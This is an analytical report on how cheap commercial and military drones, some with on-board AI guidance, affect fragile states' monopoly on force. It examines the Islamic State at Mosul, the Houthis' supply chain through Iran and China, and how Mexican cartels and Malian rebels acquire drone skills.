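# Cheap drones, on-board AI and the state's monopoly on force in fragile states

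## Armed groups, fragile states and the state's monopoly on force

Armed drones have existed for decades, but governments owned nearly all of them until the mid-2010s. Since then, insurgents, militias and drug cartels have turned cheap commercial drones into weapons, and the war in Ukraine has led to their mass production. Ukraine alone expects to build about seven million drones in 2026, according to the Egmont Institute (2026), a Belgian think tank. Software on small on-board computers has also begun to do some of the steering and targeting. These changes most affect weak governments, which already struggle to keep order against armed groups, meaning organised forces outside any recognised government's army or police. How much power cheap drones shift from these governments to armed groups depends partly on what a government's control over violence consists of.

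### Weber's two conditions

Discussions of the state's monopoly on force usually start with the German sociologist Max Weber. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, he defined the state as the body of people who lay claim "(successfully)" to a monopoly on the legitimate use of force in a given territory. He considered force the means peculiar to the state, though not the one it mainly relies on. Other people or bodies have a right to use force only as far as the state allows. A security guard, for example, may wrestle a thief to the ground because the law lets him. Weber also thought this arrangement was fairly new, since clans and many other institutions had once used force routinely.

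Weber's definition sets two conditions, and a state can meet one without the other. The first is legitimacy, meaning that people accept the state as the source of any right to use violence. The second is actual control, which Weber expressed with the bracketed word "successfully". A bank robbery does not end the monopoly, because the police come and hardly anyone thinks the robber had a right to use force. But the monopoly does not hold in a valley where the police never come and a militia runs the roadblocks, collects the taxes and punishes thieves.

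A fragile state is a state whose government cannot reliably police, tax or serve part of its territory. Such a government may still have its seat at the United Nations, its embassies, its courts and its right to sign loans and arms contracts. These rest largely on recognition by other governments, which seldom withdraw it because a province has slipped away. Control has to be paid for every month in salaries, fuel and garrisons, and a poor government tends to spend what it has on the capital and the main roads. So the formal claim can outlast the control by decades. (Legitimacy in the eyes of the people who live in the lost valley is another thing again, and may go sooner.)

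Aircraft used to make up for some of this weakness. A government that could not hold a road could still watch it from the air, bomb the men who blocked it and fly supplies to a cut-off garrison. Britain policed Iraq this way in the 1920s. Rebels could match an army's rifles and sometimes its mortars, but for about a century they could not match its planes, which need trained pilots, runways, spare parts and a lot of money. Swed and a co-author argue in *Off The Shelf* that air power was scarce because it was costly and complex, and that commercial drones have widened the range of those who can use it. In an early attempt in 2006, the Lebanese movement Hezbollah sent three armed drones towards Israel, and Israeli F-16 jets shot down all three. The next recorded drone attack by an armed group came eight years later.

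The models in *The proliferation of drones to violent nonstate actors* (2020) help explain the spread of drones to armed groups. They account for what suppliers are willing to provide and what buyers want and can operate. For military drones, the models supported the conventional view that armed groups were unlikely to get them. Adding civilian drones reversed the result, because these are cheap and simple, and because groups that ignore the laws of war have little need for the expensive precision that law-abiding armies look for.

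### Four kinds of drone

Camera quadcopters, used by hobbyists and wedding photographers, have four rotors and an autopilot that holds them steady in wind. An early bestseller cost $629 in 2013 and had a control range of 300 metres. By 2025 a top model cost under $2,500, flew for 51 minutes and had a control range of more than 30 km, according to *Moving Targets*, a Combating Terrorism Center survey of what the war in Ukraine means for terrorism. Soldiers use these drones to scout, correct artillery fire and drop small bombs. Comparable military models cost about ten times as much.

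First-person-view (FPV) drones grew out of racing quadcopters. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera and usually flies it into the target, so most FPVs make one trip. The Combating Terrorism Center gives a typical cost below $500 and a range of about 20 km, but the range of cheap models is growing quickly. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's $500 Vyriy FPV drone just flew 110 km* (2026) describes a model that does a job that used to require a $5,000 aircraft.

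Both kinds normally depend on a radio link, and jamming, which drowns out the signal, can make them crash or miss. A fibre-optic drone has no radio link to jam. It is usually an FPV that unreels a thin cable as it flies, and the cable carries the pilot's commands out and the picture back. The cable adds $200 or more to the price, and its weight leaves less room for a warhead. Cables of 10 to 20 km were standard in mid-2025, while RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) reports some of up to 50 km. Soldiers in Ukraine's National Guard value the trade-off enough that fibre-optic drones went from about a fifth of those in use to 70%, as Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%*.

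One-way attack drones are bigger than FPVs and fly much further. They look like small propeller planes, fly to a set point and blow up there. The best known is the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, which is slow (about 190 km/h) and has a claimed range of 2,500 km; some have certainly flown more than 1,200 km. Its exact price isn't publicly known, but the Combating Terrorism Center estimates perhaps $35,000 and the Egmont Institute roughly $50,000, as much as 70 to 100 basic FPVs. Some newer models fall between FPVs and the Shahed. LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site, lists one with a range of up to 600 km and a claimed price of $25,000 to $30,000. Ukraine's industry uses finer categories. The KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025) has separate headings for heavy bombers and for interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in the air.

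### Who picks the target

Any of these aircraft can be flown with more or less human control. At the simplest level, a pilot steers all the way to impact. That was still the norm in Ukraine in 2024, when Kyiv ordered nearly two million drones and an analyst could confirm AI guidance in only about 10,000 (Breaking Defense, 2025).

Terminal guidance steers a drone over the last 100 to 1,000 metres of its flight. The pilot still chooses the target, finding it on the video and locking on to it, and the software then keeps the drone pointed at it even if jamming cuts the link. The Kyiv Independent compares this to the focus tracking in an ordinary digital camera and does not consider it much of a revolution.

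Some weapons go further and choose their own targets. An expert group under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has worked for years on a definition of them. The group's draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), covers any system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. A weapon still falls under the definition if a person sets its parameters beforehand, so a drone ordered to find and strike any tank in a given area would count. A later version, quoted in Sari's *Target Selection by AWS* (2026), has nearly the same wording. The group argued for two years over whether to include the word "identify". The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* treats selection as the core of the matter, because it separates these systems from weapons that merely carry force to a target someone has already picked. In November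 2026 a UN conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on these weapons, which Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes to American and Russian opposition.

Some Ukrainian products can already run the whole process from search to strike, according to the Combating Terrorism Center. They were the exception in early 2025. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes AI that took over single jobs, such as recognising or tracking a target, and typically did not run the whole process. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* places autonomy on two levels, inside the drone and in the software that coordinates many drones at once, so a definition that covers only the aircraft would miss the second.

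For an armed group, the practical difference is mostly in how many pilots it needs and how skilled they must be. Terminal guidance helps a mediocre pilot through the hardest seconds of the flight. A drone that finds its own target needs no pilot for the attack, so one person could in principle launch dozens.

### Mosul, and the first counts

The Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, was the first to show on a large scale what an armed group could do with cheap drones. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) dates the group's first drone killing to October 2016, when a bomb hidden in a drone killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. In January 2017 the group released a video of its quadcopters dropping small bombs on its enemies. By the spring, as Iraqi forces fought to retake Mosul, it was carrying out between 60 and more than 100 such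 attacks a month across Iraq and Syria. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US special operations, recalled a 24-hour period in which some 70 drones were in the air and the Iraqi advance nearly stopped. At one point 12 were overhead, flying beneath the coalition's jets, and the troops below could respond only with small arms.

The Islamic State's drone campaign had faded by September 2017, when observers reported only seven sightings all month. Rassler says the drones killed relatively few people and had no lasting effect, though he expected others to copy the method. The Soufan Center, a security research group, judged the attacks alarming but far from a game-changer. The Combating Terrorism Center credits American jamming with most of the recovery from the drone threat. The Islamic State had captured Mosul in 2014, well before it could drop bombs from quadcopters. The drones may have made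 the later battle for the city slower and more frightening, but the group still lost it in the months around the campaign's peak.

Haugstvedt and Jacobsen (2020) looked beyond Mosul in *Taking Fourth-Generation Warfare to the Skies*, using news reports and databases to gather 440 cases of armed groups using weaponised drones. Most of the targets were guarded or fortified, such as military positions, and the attacks had not caused mass casualties. This pattern fits insurgents trying to weaken an army better than terrorists trying to attack crowds.

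*Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (Haugstvedt, 2024) extends the count through 2023, to 1,122 attacks. Of these, 50.8% got through, defenders intercepted 37.3%, and the outcome of the rest is unknown. The 2020 study counted only 21% as intercepted, so defenders seem to have improved. But many of the attacks crossed into Saudi Arabia or Israel or took place over the Red Sea, where some of the world's best-equipped forces were defending. A fragile state's army would probably intercept a smaller share. The 623 attacks with a known toll killed 494 people, fewer than one per attack, and at least 200 of them died in two attacks that also involved missiles. In 79% of all attacks, the group used a single drone.

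These figures are limited to what journalists and officials noticed and could document. They probably omit drones that crashed in fields because of jamming. Mexican officials report far more cartel attacks than the 22 in the data, but without the dates, places and targets Haugstvedt would need to check them.

### The claim as a chain

Armed groups that use drones seem to contest the state's control of force, as rebels with rifles do, without refuting its right to use force. Moreland (2025), in *Rogues with Robots*, makes the stronger claim that armed drones in such groups' hands refute the state's exclusive prerogative to control airspace and legitimise violence, which seems to go too far. Delina Goxho's brief for the Egmont Institute, *No Monopoly Left*, is mostly concerned with a different monopoly, the hold that rich Western states once had on drone warfare. Weak governments can now buy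 cheap air power too, and much of her evidence concerns governments that used their drones at home, as Ethiopia's did in its Amhara region, where more than 70 strikes since 2023 have killed at least 669 people.

The stronger claim, that drones take power from fragile states and give it to armed groups, holds only if a group can do five things:

1. get drones, and keep getting them as it loses them;
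2. learn to fly and maintain them;
3. hit targets despite jamming and other defences;
4. impose costs that the government cannot bear;
5. turn those costs into control of people and territory.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so a failure at any step weakens the whole claim. If, for illustration, a group had an 80% chance of managing each step once it had managed the previous one, its chance of completing all five would be about one in three. Someone can therefore be confident about each step and still doubt the conclusion. A group that never governs a village can still use drones to close an airport or frighten ships away from a strait. The Islamic State in Mosul easily managed the early steps and did real harm for a few months, but failed at the final one.

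### Four cases

The armed forces and volunteers who have used cheap drones most have very different aims, and the chain has different implications for each of them.

Yemen's Houthis come closest to being a state themselves. They govern territory, including the capital. Iran sponsors them and supplies them with drones, though they also produce their own. Haugstvedt attributes 431 of the 1,122 attacks to them, more than to any other group. They account for every recorded attack on commercial shipping and 88.2% of those on civilian airports, which he interprets as an attempt to change other governments' policies. The Houthis took the capital in 2014, before drones were an important part of their arsenal, so drones can hardly explain how they came to power. Drones may do more to explain how the Houthis keep power and why distant governments have to reckon with them.

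Mexico's cartels seek profit. They need officials to stay away from their smuggling routes and rivals to stay out of their towns, but they don't need to run a national government. Their drones scout routes and carry drugs and bombs, and the recorded attacks have hit other cartels as well as soldiers and police. The cartels weaken the government's control this way without claiming to be a legitimate alternative to it. For a cartel, breaking the state's monopoly on force may therefore mean only that patrols avoid a district.

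In Ukraine the volunteers fight for their state. Civilians learn to assemble drones at home, and one person might make ten a month. The drones go through a quality check before they go to the front. This does not breach the state's monopoly on force as Weber defined it, because the government permits it. Ukraine is a useful comparison because it shows how quickly ordinary people can acquire a supply of drones and the necessary skills, and what an organised state can then do with them.

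Myanmar's army overthrew an elected government in 2021. The People's Defence Force, the main resistance force in the 27 cases Haugstvedt recorded there, has used drones mostly against the junta's troops. The junta controls the air force and the ministries, but its opponents deny its right to them. If drones help the resistance take and run a district, the junta loses control of it, but whether the state's legitimate monopoly on force has shrunk depends on which side one considers Myanmar's legitimate government.

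## How armed groups obtain and build drones: the Houthi supply chain

Few armed groups have solved the problem of supply as thoroughly as Yemen's Houthis. When they took the capital, Sana'a, in September 2014, their most advanced weapons were rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank missiles. A decade later they were launching drones at targets in Israel, up to 2,600 km away. The most detailed account of this change is a February 2026 report by the Century Foundation, an American think tank. Its researchers think "arms smuggling" no longer describes what the Houthis do. Iran still matters a great deal, but the group now assembles many of its weapons at home, and partly manufactures some of them, from materials it buys around the world.

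Much of the evidence covers drones and missiles together, which makes it easy to mistake the Houthis' ability to build one for an ability to build the other. A one-way attack drone flies slowly and needs only a modest engine, while a ballistic missile needs a large rocket motor, as well as heat protection and steering that work at very high speed. A workshop that makes hundreds of drones may therefore be unable to make a ballistic missile.

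### From captured missiles to local workshops

Advisers from Hezbollah, which Iran also backs, began working with the Houthis around 2006. They sent few weapons at first, partly because rifles were easy to find in Yemen. When the Houthis took Sana'a, they gained the national army's stockpile, including Soviet-era and North Korean Scud missiles. The Scuds were their main long-range weapons for the first years of the civil war, and the Century Foundation's researchers think the group had probably used them up by mid-2017.

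From about 2018 the Houthis relied on missiles and drones that Iran had supplied or designed. Getting them into Yemen was harder than it had been early in the war, when Iranian cargo planes and ships reportedly unloaded in Sana'a and at Houthi-held ports. A Saudi-led coalition had since joined the war on the government's side, stopped international flights to Sana'a and tightened its control of the waters around Yemen. Smugglers now had to bring Iranian weapons in by small boat and then overland.

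Local production became visible at about the same time. In 2018 Houthi media broadcast the group's de facto president touring workshops where Yemenis were making drone airframes and assembling other weapons. This was propaganda and would be weak evidence on its own, but Yemeni security forces started seizing large amounts of drone components the same year. Around 2020, UN investigators and other arms specialists noticed that some of the missiles, drones and landmines they recovered were more crudely built than earlier, Iranian-made ones. That is fairly good evidence of local production, because nobody has much reason to fake crude workmanship.

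Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that inspects captured weapons and traces their parts, concluded in an early dispatch that the Houthis could make some drone components themselves but bought the more sophisticated electronics abroad.

The Houthis now have at least four lines of production or assembly: landmines and improvised explosives, cruise and ballistic missiles, flying and seaborne drones, and some small arms. In October 2025 their leader, Abdul-Malik al-Houthi, claimed that Yemen ranked first among Arab states in military industry. The Century Foundation's researchers consider this an exaggeration that leaves out Iran, but "not as far-fetched as it might seem".

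### What the seizures reveal

The Century Foundation's team carried out about 150 interviews, many with military, security and intelligence officials. They also built a database of more than 370 items from almost 140 seizures of goods bound for the Houthis, using American military announcements, UN reports, local news and documents that officials shared privately. They added ship-tracking data and satellite images to this evidence.

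The database suggests that the Houthis' imports have shifted towards components and materials, and towards Chinese goods. By 2020 about 35% of recorded seizures were of components and raw materials, mainly for landmines. In 2024 and 2025 materials for making arms accounted for more than 80% of the items seized, and complete weapons for the rest. Of the forty items that authorities seized between 2015 and 2018, 37.5% were Iranian, 15% Russian and 5% Chinese, while about 30% were of unknown origin. Between 2021 and 2025 China was the largest source, with 35%, followed by Iran with 21%.

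The team also measured night-time light at six sites in northern Yemen that the Houthis probably use to make or store weapons. The light faded early in the war as the power grid decayed, levelled off by 2018 and began to climb in 2020. It rose most steeply between 2023 and 2025, which matches the surge in component shipments. Brightness alone can't show whether a site is a drone workshop or a barracks with a new generator, and the researchers say only that the increase lends some weight to the claims of local production. American aircraft later bombed all six sites, so US planners evidently suspected them too, although they may have relied on some of the same information.

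These figures are all less reliable than they look. An item in the database can be anything from bullets to fertiliser to a precision machine tool, so a share of items isn't a share of tonnage or firepower. The 35% for 2020 is a share of seizures, while the 80% is a share of items, so the two can't be compared directly.

Seizures depend on where inspectors look, which biases the data. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025) attributes the recent increase in detections to air strikes on Hodeidah, a port the Houthis hold. The damage diverted ships to Aden, where government officers could open the containers. Container ships tend to bring parts and machinery, so more inspections at Aden would raise the share of parts in the data even if the Houthis' orders had not changed. American-led naval patrols create the opposite bias, because they concentrate on boats leaving Iranian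 ports and so find Iranian weapons.

The UN experts had no arms specialist while they were writing their report, and the Houthis did not let them into Houthi territory. When the report closed, 55 of the experts' 87 official letters were still unanswered.

Nobody knows how many of the arms bound for Yemen get through, but Century Foundation researchers guess that authorities seize 10% to 20% of them, which would mean that four to nine shipments arrive for each one seized. They base this partly on interception rates for drugs and guns elsewhere and partly on comparing the drone engines seized with the drones the Houthis are known to have launched.

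For missiles, the guess looks much too high. The Houthis have fired hundreds of ballistic missiles, but in the whole war their opponents have captured only five motors for them. All five were on a dhow, a traditional trading vessel, that CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East, reported seizing near Somalia in January 2024. Nobody has ever intercepted a motor for the longer-range solid-fuel missiles. These motors are large and heavy, and how they reached Yemen is still a matter of conjecture. The database may therefore represent the drone trade fairly well but the missile trade quite poorly.

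"Chinese origin" means that an item was made in China, but it doesn't establish who bought it or who knew where it was going. The Sana'a Center, a Yemeni research institute, describes Chinese support for the Houthis as mainly indirect, and Beijing denies any wrongdoing. Wolf-Christian Paes, formerly the arms expert on the UN panel and a contributor to the Century Foundation's research, told Gornall (2026), in *The supply chains and gaps in export controls*, that companies in third countries had legally exported components to China before others re-exported them and smuggled them into Yemen. Other Chinese goods probably went to Iran first, a route investigators have traced for a large batch of the Houthis' Chinese-made rifles. Counting by country of manufacture therefore tends to understate Iran's role.

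### Two cargoes from 2025

In June 2025 the National Resistance Forces, an armed faction loyal to Yemen's recognised government, stopped a dhow carrying about 750 tons of weapons, components and chemicals to a Houthi port. It is the largest documented Iranian arms shipment to the Houthis. The cargo included more than a hundred drone engines, at least six anti-ship cruise missiles, more than fifty seeker heads (which help a missile find its target), dozens of parts for surface-to-air missiles and an anti-drone missile that Iran had unveiled only months earlier. Officials of the force say the crew told them the boat had made the same trip twelve times in 18 months. That number may be inflated, because the crew were prisoners talking to a party to the war.

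A few weeks later, between July and October, security services in Aden intercepted dozens of container shipments originally bound for Hodeidah, one of which had 44 containers. The shipments contained drones, drone components and a good deal of modern factory equipment, which arms experts thought would suit semi-industrial production of drones, missiles and small arms.

The cargoes from the containers and the dhow suggest that the Houthis' reliance on Iran depended on the weapon. They were importing engines, components and machinery so that they could do more of the work on drones themselves, but their most complex missiles were Iranian-made imports.

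The Houthis don't always admit to foreign help. In 2025 they shot down at least seven American Reaper drones within a few weeks and said they had used home-made systems. Toomey (2025), an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, thinks the surface-to-air missiles on the dhow cast doubt on that claim.

Conflict Armament Research's *Analysing Houthi Missile Components*, from May 2026, covers more than 800 missile and drone components seized in the Red Sea in 2024 and 2025. According to The Jerusalem Post, which quotes the study at length, the missiles arrived in pieces, with coded labels showing which piece belonged to which missile. The labels used Iranian names, not the ones the Houthis use. Rob Hunter-Perkins, the organisation's head of research, calls the missiles "DIY kits" in an interview with AlTaher, in *Houthis expand arsenal with drones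 and missiles from Iran*, and says a weapon in pieces is harder to detect. So the Houthis have the skill to assemble an advanced missile, which is more than they had in 2014 but much less than the skill needed to make one.

The same study found that the components bore the marks of companies from at least 16 countries and territories, including the United States, Germany and Japan, and that some were counterfeit. Only 5% could be linked to Iranian production, although the shipment was Iranian by every account. Iran, like the Houthis, buys most of its electronics abroad. It contributes the design, the choice of parts that work together, and the instructions.

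### What the Houthis still need from Iran

The Houthis' dependence on Iran is clearest in design. An arms expert commissioned by the Century Foundation compared the Houthis' most-used missiles and drones with Iran's and found an Iranian counterpart for every major system. Arms experts believe that the Sammad drones, which the Houthis build themselves and have sent as far as Israel, are also an Iranian design, although nobody had seen them in Iran's own arsenal. Sammads later appeared in parades by Iranian-backed militias in Iraq.

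For missiles, the dependence on Iran also extends to hardware. The Houthis can make the body and the propellant, but the Century Foundation's researchers think they rely on Iran for guidance systems and critical parts such as motors. They can build much more of a drone themselves, and by 2024 they could also repair their drones. Hezbollah was more dependent in 2005. According to *Beyond the Axis*, the Century Foundation's follow-up report on Iran's network of allied groups, it had three Iranian surveillance drones, of which one had crashed and another had sat broken until an Iranian technician came to repair it.

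The Houthis probably still cannot build some drones themselves. Simple one-way models with a range of around 200 km are easy enough to make locally from commercial parts, but the much larger Shahed-136 is more complicated. It appeared in Houthi hands in January 2021, and the Houthis say they were the first to use it, but there is no conclusive evidence that they have used it.

Iran has also trained people, which cannot be seen from seizures. The Century Foundation documented thirty to forty Houthi operatives receiving specialist drone and missile training in Syria in 2023, and more than seventy technicians at a single session in Iraq in 2024. Estimates of the number of foreign advisers inside Yemen vary widely. Yemeni politicians say more than 1,500, while a former senior American officer says "dozens". Air strikes can destroy workshops more easily than they can eliminate this kind of knowledge.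 American intelligence officials concluded that the two-month US bombing campaign of 2025 had done the Houthis only limited damage.

### Hydrogen cylinders and Chinese missile parts

Two finds, one involving drones and the other missiles, suggest that the Houthis want to go beyond what Iran gives them.

In August 2024 the National Resistance Forces seized a cargo in the Red Sea, and investigators from Conflict Armament Research examined a sample of it that November. Their report, *Hydrogen-powered Houthi drones* (2025), describes gas cylinders whose paperwork showed they were meant for hydrogen fuel cells in drones. A fuel cell turns hydrogen into electricity, and drones that run on one can reportedly fly at least three times as far as drones with lithium batteries. They are also much quieter than drones with petrol engines. As far as the investigators know, no other armed group has tried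 to power drones this way.

But they found only the cylinders and fittings that would feed fuel cells, not the cells that produce the power, so they had documented an attempt at hydrogen power. The Jerusalem Post's *Houthis expand Red Sea threat with Iranian weapons, foreign tech*, which summarised the organisation's newer findings in September 2026, still described hydrogen as an example of Houthi research and development, built on Iranian technology. It also mentions small FPV drones among the weapons the group has gathered for fighting inside Yemen, where long range matters less.

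A more recent find, of missile parts, is in some ways more serious. In July 2026 Yemen's government released information about two shipments from China that its officers had intercepted on the way to Hodeidah. That October, Conflict Armament Research concluded that the parts were for a version of the Kheibar Shekan, an Iranian precision-guided ballistic missile with a range of about 2,000 km. They included pieces of rocket motors and material for heat shields. Fabian Hinz, a senior analyst at the organisation, said that producing such parts would have required design information about the missile, and that they did not have a variety of civilian uses (Metz, 2026, *Yemen's Houthis look to build ballistic missiles with more Chinese supplies*). Most of what the Houthis buy in China, such as drone engines and circuit boards, could plausibly be for something else.

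Hinz also said that this type of missile is very hard to smuggle and can't simply be taken apart and put back together. That would be a reason to make it in Yemen. It is unclear how close the Houthis are to doing so because they camouflage their weapons facilities so well, as Hinz said in remarks reported by i24NEWS's *Houthis in Yemen attempting to produce advanced ballistic missile using Chinese-delivered parts* (2026). China says it respects the UN arms ban on the group. Yemen specialists cited by Metz think that even a missile with a Chinese-made motor case would need Iranian navigation and control systems.

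The hydrogen cylinders and missile parts show that the Houthis have ambition, money and buyers abroad who know what to ask for, but they are not proof of independence. No one has seen a weapon made with either in use.

### Does the supply hold when Iran is under attack?

The 2026 war with Iran was a rough test of how much the Houthis rely on Iranian supplies. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February, and the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, described Bandar Abbas, the Iranian port where the supply line begins, as under sustained bombardment that spring. On 27 March, Yemeni government forces stopped a vessel that had left the port two weeks earlier. It was carrying copper wire and medicines but, as far as is known, no weapons parts. The United States later blockaded Iran.

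In the autumn the Houthis were nonetheless firing long-range drones and ballistic missiles in a new war with Saudi Arabia. This would be expected whether they could build most of their drones without Iran or were drawing on a large stockpile. There is good reason to think they had such a stockpile, because by the Century Foundation's measures the flow of goods into Yemen rose sharply after a truce in 2022, peaked in 2023 and stayed at historically high levels afterwards. A few months of war can't show which explanation is right, but a year or two of blockade might.

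Some older evidence suggests that supply does limit the Houthis. During their 2024 campaign against Red Sea shipping, the attacks stopped several times, for between a week and eleven days. The Century Foundation's researchers think the most likely reason is that the Houthis had run out of arms, though they allow that there are others. If they are right, local production had shortened the shortages by then but not ended them. Paes doubts that blocking supplies from Iran would alone end the threat now, because the Houthis keep expanding their own production.

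### How many groups could do the same

The Century Foundation calls the Houthi case a template that other armed groups could follow. This seems right about buying but rather doubtful about the rest.

An armed group no longer needs a friendly government or an arms dealer to get a small aircraft engine, since commercial manufacturers in China sell them in almost unlimited numbers. The Islamic State had no state sponsor, but an 18-month investigation by Conflict Armament Research mapped how its buyers used front companies and stand-in purchasers to obtain goods and technology for its weapons programmes around the world. Even so, the drones that made it famous at Mosul were quadcopters.

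Building long-range drones year after year seems to take much more than the parts themselves. The Houthis have a sponsor that gives them proven designs and trains their technicians. They hold ports on a busy sea route. They have governed the capital and much of the north-west for more than a decade, and the UN experts describe a steady income from taxes, levies, extortion and full control of the telephone network. A factory needs all of this, unlike a cell with a few quadcopters, because it has to stay in one place, keep its skilled workers and pay to replace seized shipments.

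*Beyond the Axis* describes the process as a ladder in which Iran and Hezbollah court a group, train it, arm it and eventually teach it to build its own weapons. A few groups reach a tipping point after which they are much harder to uproot. The report lists only Hezbollah, Hamas, the Houthis and some Iraqi militias as having developed unusual capabilities. It attributes their success only partly to outside support, since many armed groups receive help and never get this far. That is fair, but every group on the list had the same patron, and most of them governed territory or had a firm place in national politics. With so few cases, it is impossible to tell which of these conditions a new group could do without.

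The strongest argument that drone-making will spread more widely is that the Houthis may now be able to sponsor other groups themselves. According to South24, a Yemeni news site, the UN experts found that fighters from al-Shabaab, the Somali jihadist group, had received training in drone-making in Houthi areas. The Houthis also sent two military engineers to Somalia to teach drone modification. If al-Shabaab started producing its own long-range drones within a few years, the Houthi case would look much less exceptional. But training provides skills, and al-Shabaab would still need ports, money and years of relative calm.

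Most armed groups don't need a supply chain like the Houthis', because they can buy finished camera quadcopters, which requires neither a factory nor a foreign patron. Even the Houthis buy them. The cargo with the hydrogen cylinders also contained hundreds of commercial drones. These drones have a short range, so the operator has to be within a few dozen kilometres of the target.

The two kinds of supply therefore give groups different capabilities. The Houthis dominate Haugstvedt's count of attacks on ships and airports, probably in large part because so few other groups can launch anything that flies hundreds of kilometres. An insurgent group or cartel that only wants to keep soldiers out of a valley can do so with drones sold to hobbyists. For such a group, finding someone who can fly a drone well under fire is harder than getting the drone.

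## How drone skills pass from one war to the next: Mexico's cartels and Mali's rebels

A camera quadcopter hovers if its pilot lets go of the controls, but an FPV pilot must keep a very fast drone on course with much less help. A spokesman for a group of analysts who follow the cartels said in *Cartel Members Fought In Ukraine To Learn FPV Drone Skills* (Altman, 2025) that flying an FPV drone was more like flying an actual aircraft, and that combat made it harder still. Ukraine runs intensive courses for its own pilots.

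A drone unit also needs skilled people on the ground. For *Crime by Drone*, Ginn and Goodwin (2025) asked serving Ukrainian drone pilots how criminals might use what the pilots had learned in the war. They concluded that the capability still depends mainly on human expertise. Besides pilots, a group needs engineers, workshop staff, people who can modify software, and spotters. Parts are for sale online, but a gang that loses its only good technician can't replace that person as easily. Ginn and Goodwin expect most criminals to stick to smuggling and surveillance, which are easier and pay better, though they think this could change if wartime expertise reaches them.

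Mexico's cartels got drones before they could use them well. Around 2020 the Jalisco New Generation Cartel (CJNG) was trying to take the town of Tepalcatepec, in Michoacán, from a self-defence militia. According to Mexico News Daily's *Jalisco cartel adopts new tactic*, militia members found armed drones in a blood-soaked cardboard box and concluded that the operators had been injured before they could launch them. People heard explosions across the municipality, but the attacks had not hurt anyone, and the militia thought the cartel hadn't yet learned to use the drones. The first first-person-view (FPV) drone that analysts know of in Mexico also appears to have failed in an attack. It was found almost intact around March 2025.

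### Adoption-capacity theory

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that a military innovation spreads more slowly the more money it takes to adopt and the more an organisation has to change its recruiting, training and operations to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. The money needed depends mostly on the cost per unit, and is lower if the technology also has civilian uses.

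Horowitz chose cases that differ in how much money and reorganisation they require. Aircraft carriers require a lot of both, and few navies have mastered them. Nuclear weapons are very expensive but require less organisational change. Suicide bombing costs little, but a group has to find people willing to kill themselves and accept losing their knowledge. Horowitz used these differences to explain why al-Qaeda adopted suicide bombing while the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which were older and had succeeded with other methods, never did.

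He also concluded that cheap innovations threaten those who are already powerful, while innovations that require a lot of reorganisation give the first to master them a longer lead.

Small drones are cheap and have many civilian uses, so cost hardly slows their spread. The organisation needed to use them varies a great deal. A cartel that already pays lookouts can give one of them a quadcopter without changing anything else, while regular FPV attacks need training, a workshop and a steady supply of replacement drones and pilots. The theory therefore predicts that scouting drones will spread almost at once and FPVs more slowly, with young, flexible groups adopting them before old ones.

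Mexico loosely fits Horowitz's theory. CJNG, which pioneered armed drones there, dates only from around 2010 and has military-style units, whereas the Sinaloa Cartel is decades older. But CJNG was also attacking towns defended by armed militias, so it had more use for aerial bombs than a cartel that already controlled its territory. The theory explains little about such motives, and a *Book Review* in the *Yale Review of International Studies* criticises it for this. The reviewer also objects that Horowitz never properly defines organisational capacity, which makes it tempting to infer a group's capacity from its success. For cartels, researchers could avoid this by measuring something before a group adopts drones, such as how many former soldiers it employs.

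### How skills travel

Online video is the cheapest way to learn drone skills. GNET's *From Kyiv to Culiacán* (2026) describes combat footage, tactical analysis and technical advice from Ukraine circulating in online communities far from the front. Many groups probably hear of new methods this way and come to believe they work. But learners get no feedback from a video when they crash, and it is very hard to show afterwards who learned what from which clip.

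Groups also learn from being attacked, because they see what the method does and may recover the wreckage. The Watch's *Drug cartels' drone operations grow more sophisticated* mentions that Cárteles Unidos, a rival of CJNG, upgraded its drones as well. Once one cartel has a new capability, its rivals have a model to copy and a strong reason to catch up, even if no foreigner has ever taught them.

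Mexican cartels have long hired specialists. The Zetas began in the late 1990s as army special-forces deserters working for the Gulf Cartel, and LBC reports that cartels are recruiting more former police officers and soldiers. These recruits already have discipline and experience in training others, which Horowitz calls organisational capital.

Fighters who go abroad and return probably bring back the most skill, because they have practised under jamming and fire alongside experienced people. But this takes months, and some of them die. A state can shorten the process by sending trainers, as Iran did for the Houthis, or by bringing fighters to a camp. Either can transfer a whole method at once, but only if the state wants to.

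### Mali's rebels and Ukraine

In July 2024 Tuareg separatists fought a Malian army column near Tinzaouaten, on the Algerian border, and killed dozens of soldiers and Russian Wagner Group mercenaries. A few days later Andriy Yusov, a spokesman for Ukraine's military intelligence, said that the rebels had received the information they needed, and not only information. Mali broke off diplomatic relations with Ukraine in August. Ukraine's foreign ministry denied any involvement.

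In October 2024 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that the rebels had Ukrainian help with drones, including training. Ukraine's foreign ministry denied supplying any drones. The next month several rebel groups merged into the Azawad Liberation Front, which wants independence for northern Mali. The front has since published videos of FPV drone attacks on the Malian army and its Russian allies.

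Everyone who has spoken about this had a reason to distort the facts. Mali's rulers and Russia would rather blame a foreign power than explain a defeat by desert rebels. Yusov may have been boasting when Ukraine wanted to show that it could hurt Russia anywhere, and the ministry then had to repair the diplomatic damage. His remark is still hard to dismiss, since it came from Ukraine's own side and harmed Ukraine diplomatically. But it doesn't establish that Ukraine trained the rebels to use drones, because the help could have been information about a convoy's position. Some Ukrainian help seems likely, but how much of the rebels' skill came from it is unknown.

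### Mexico: from scouting to FPV attacks

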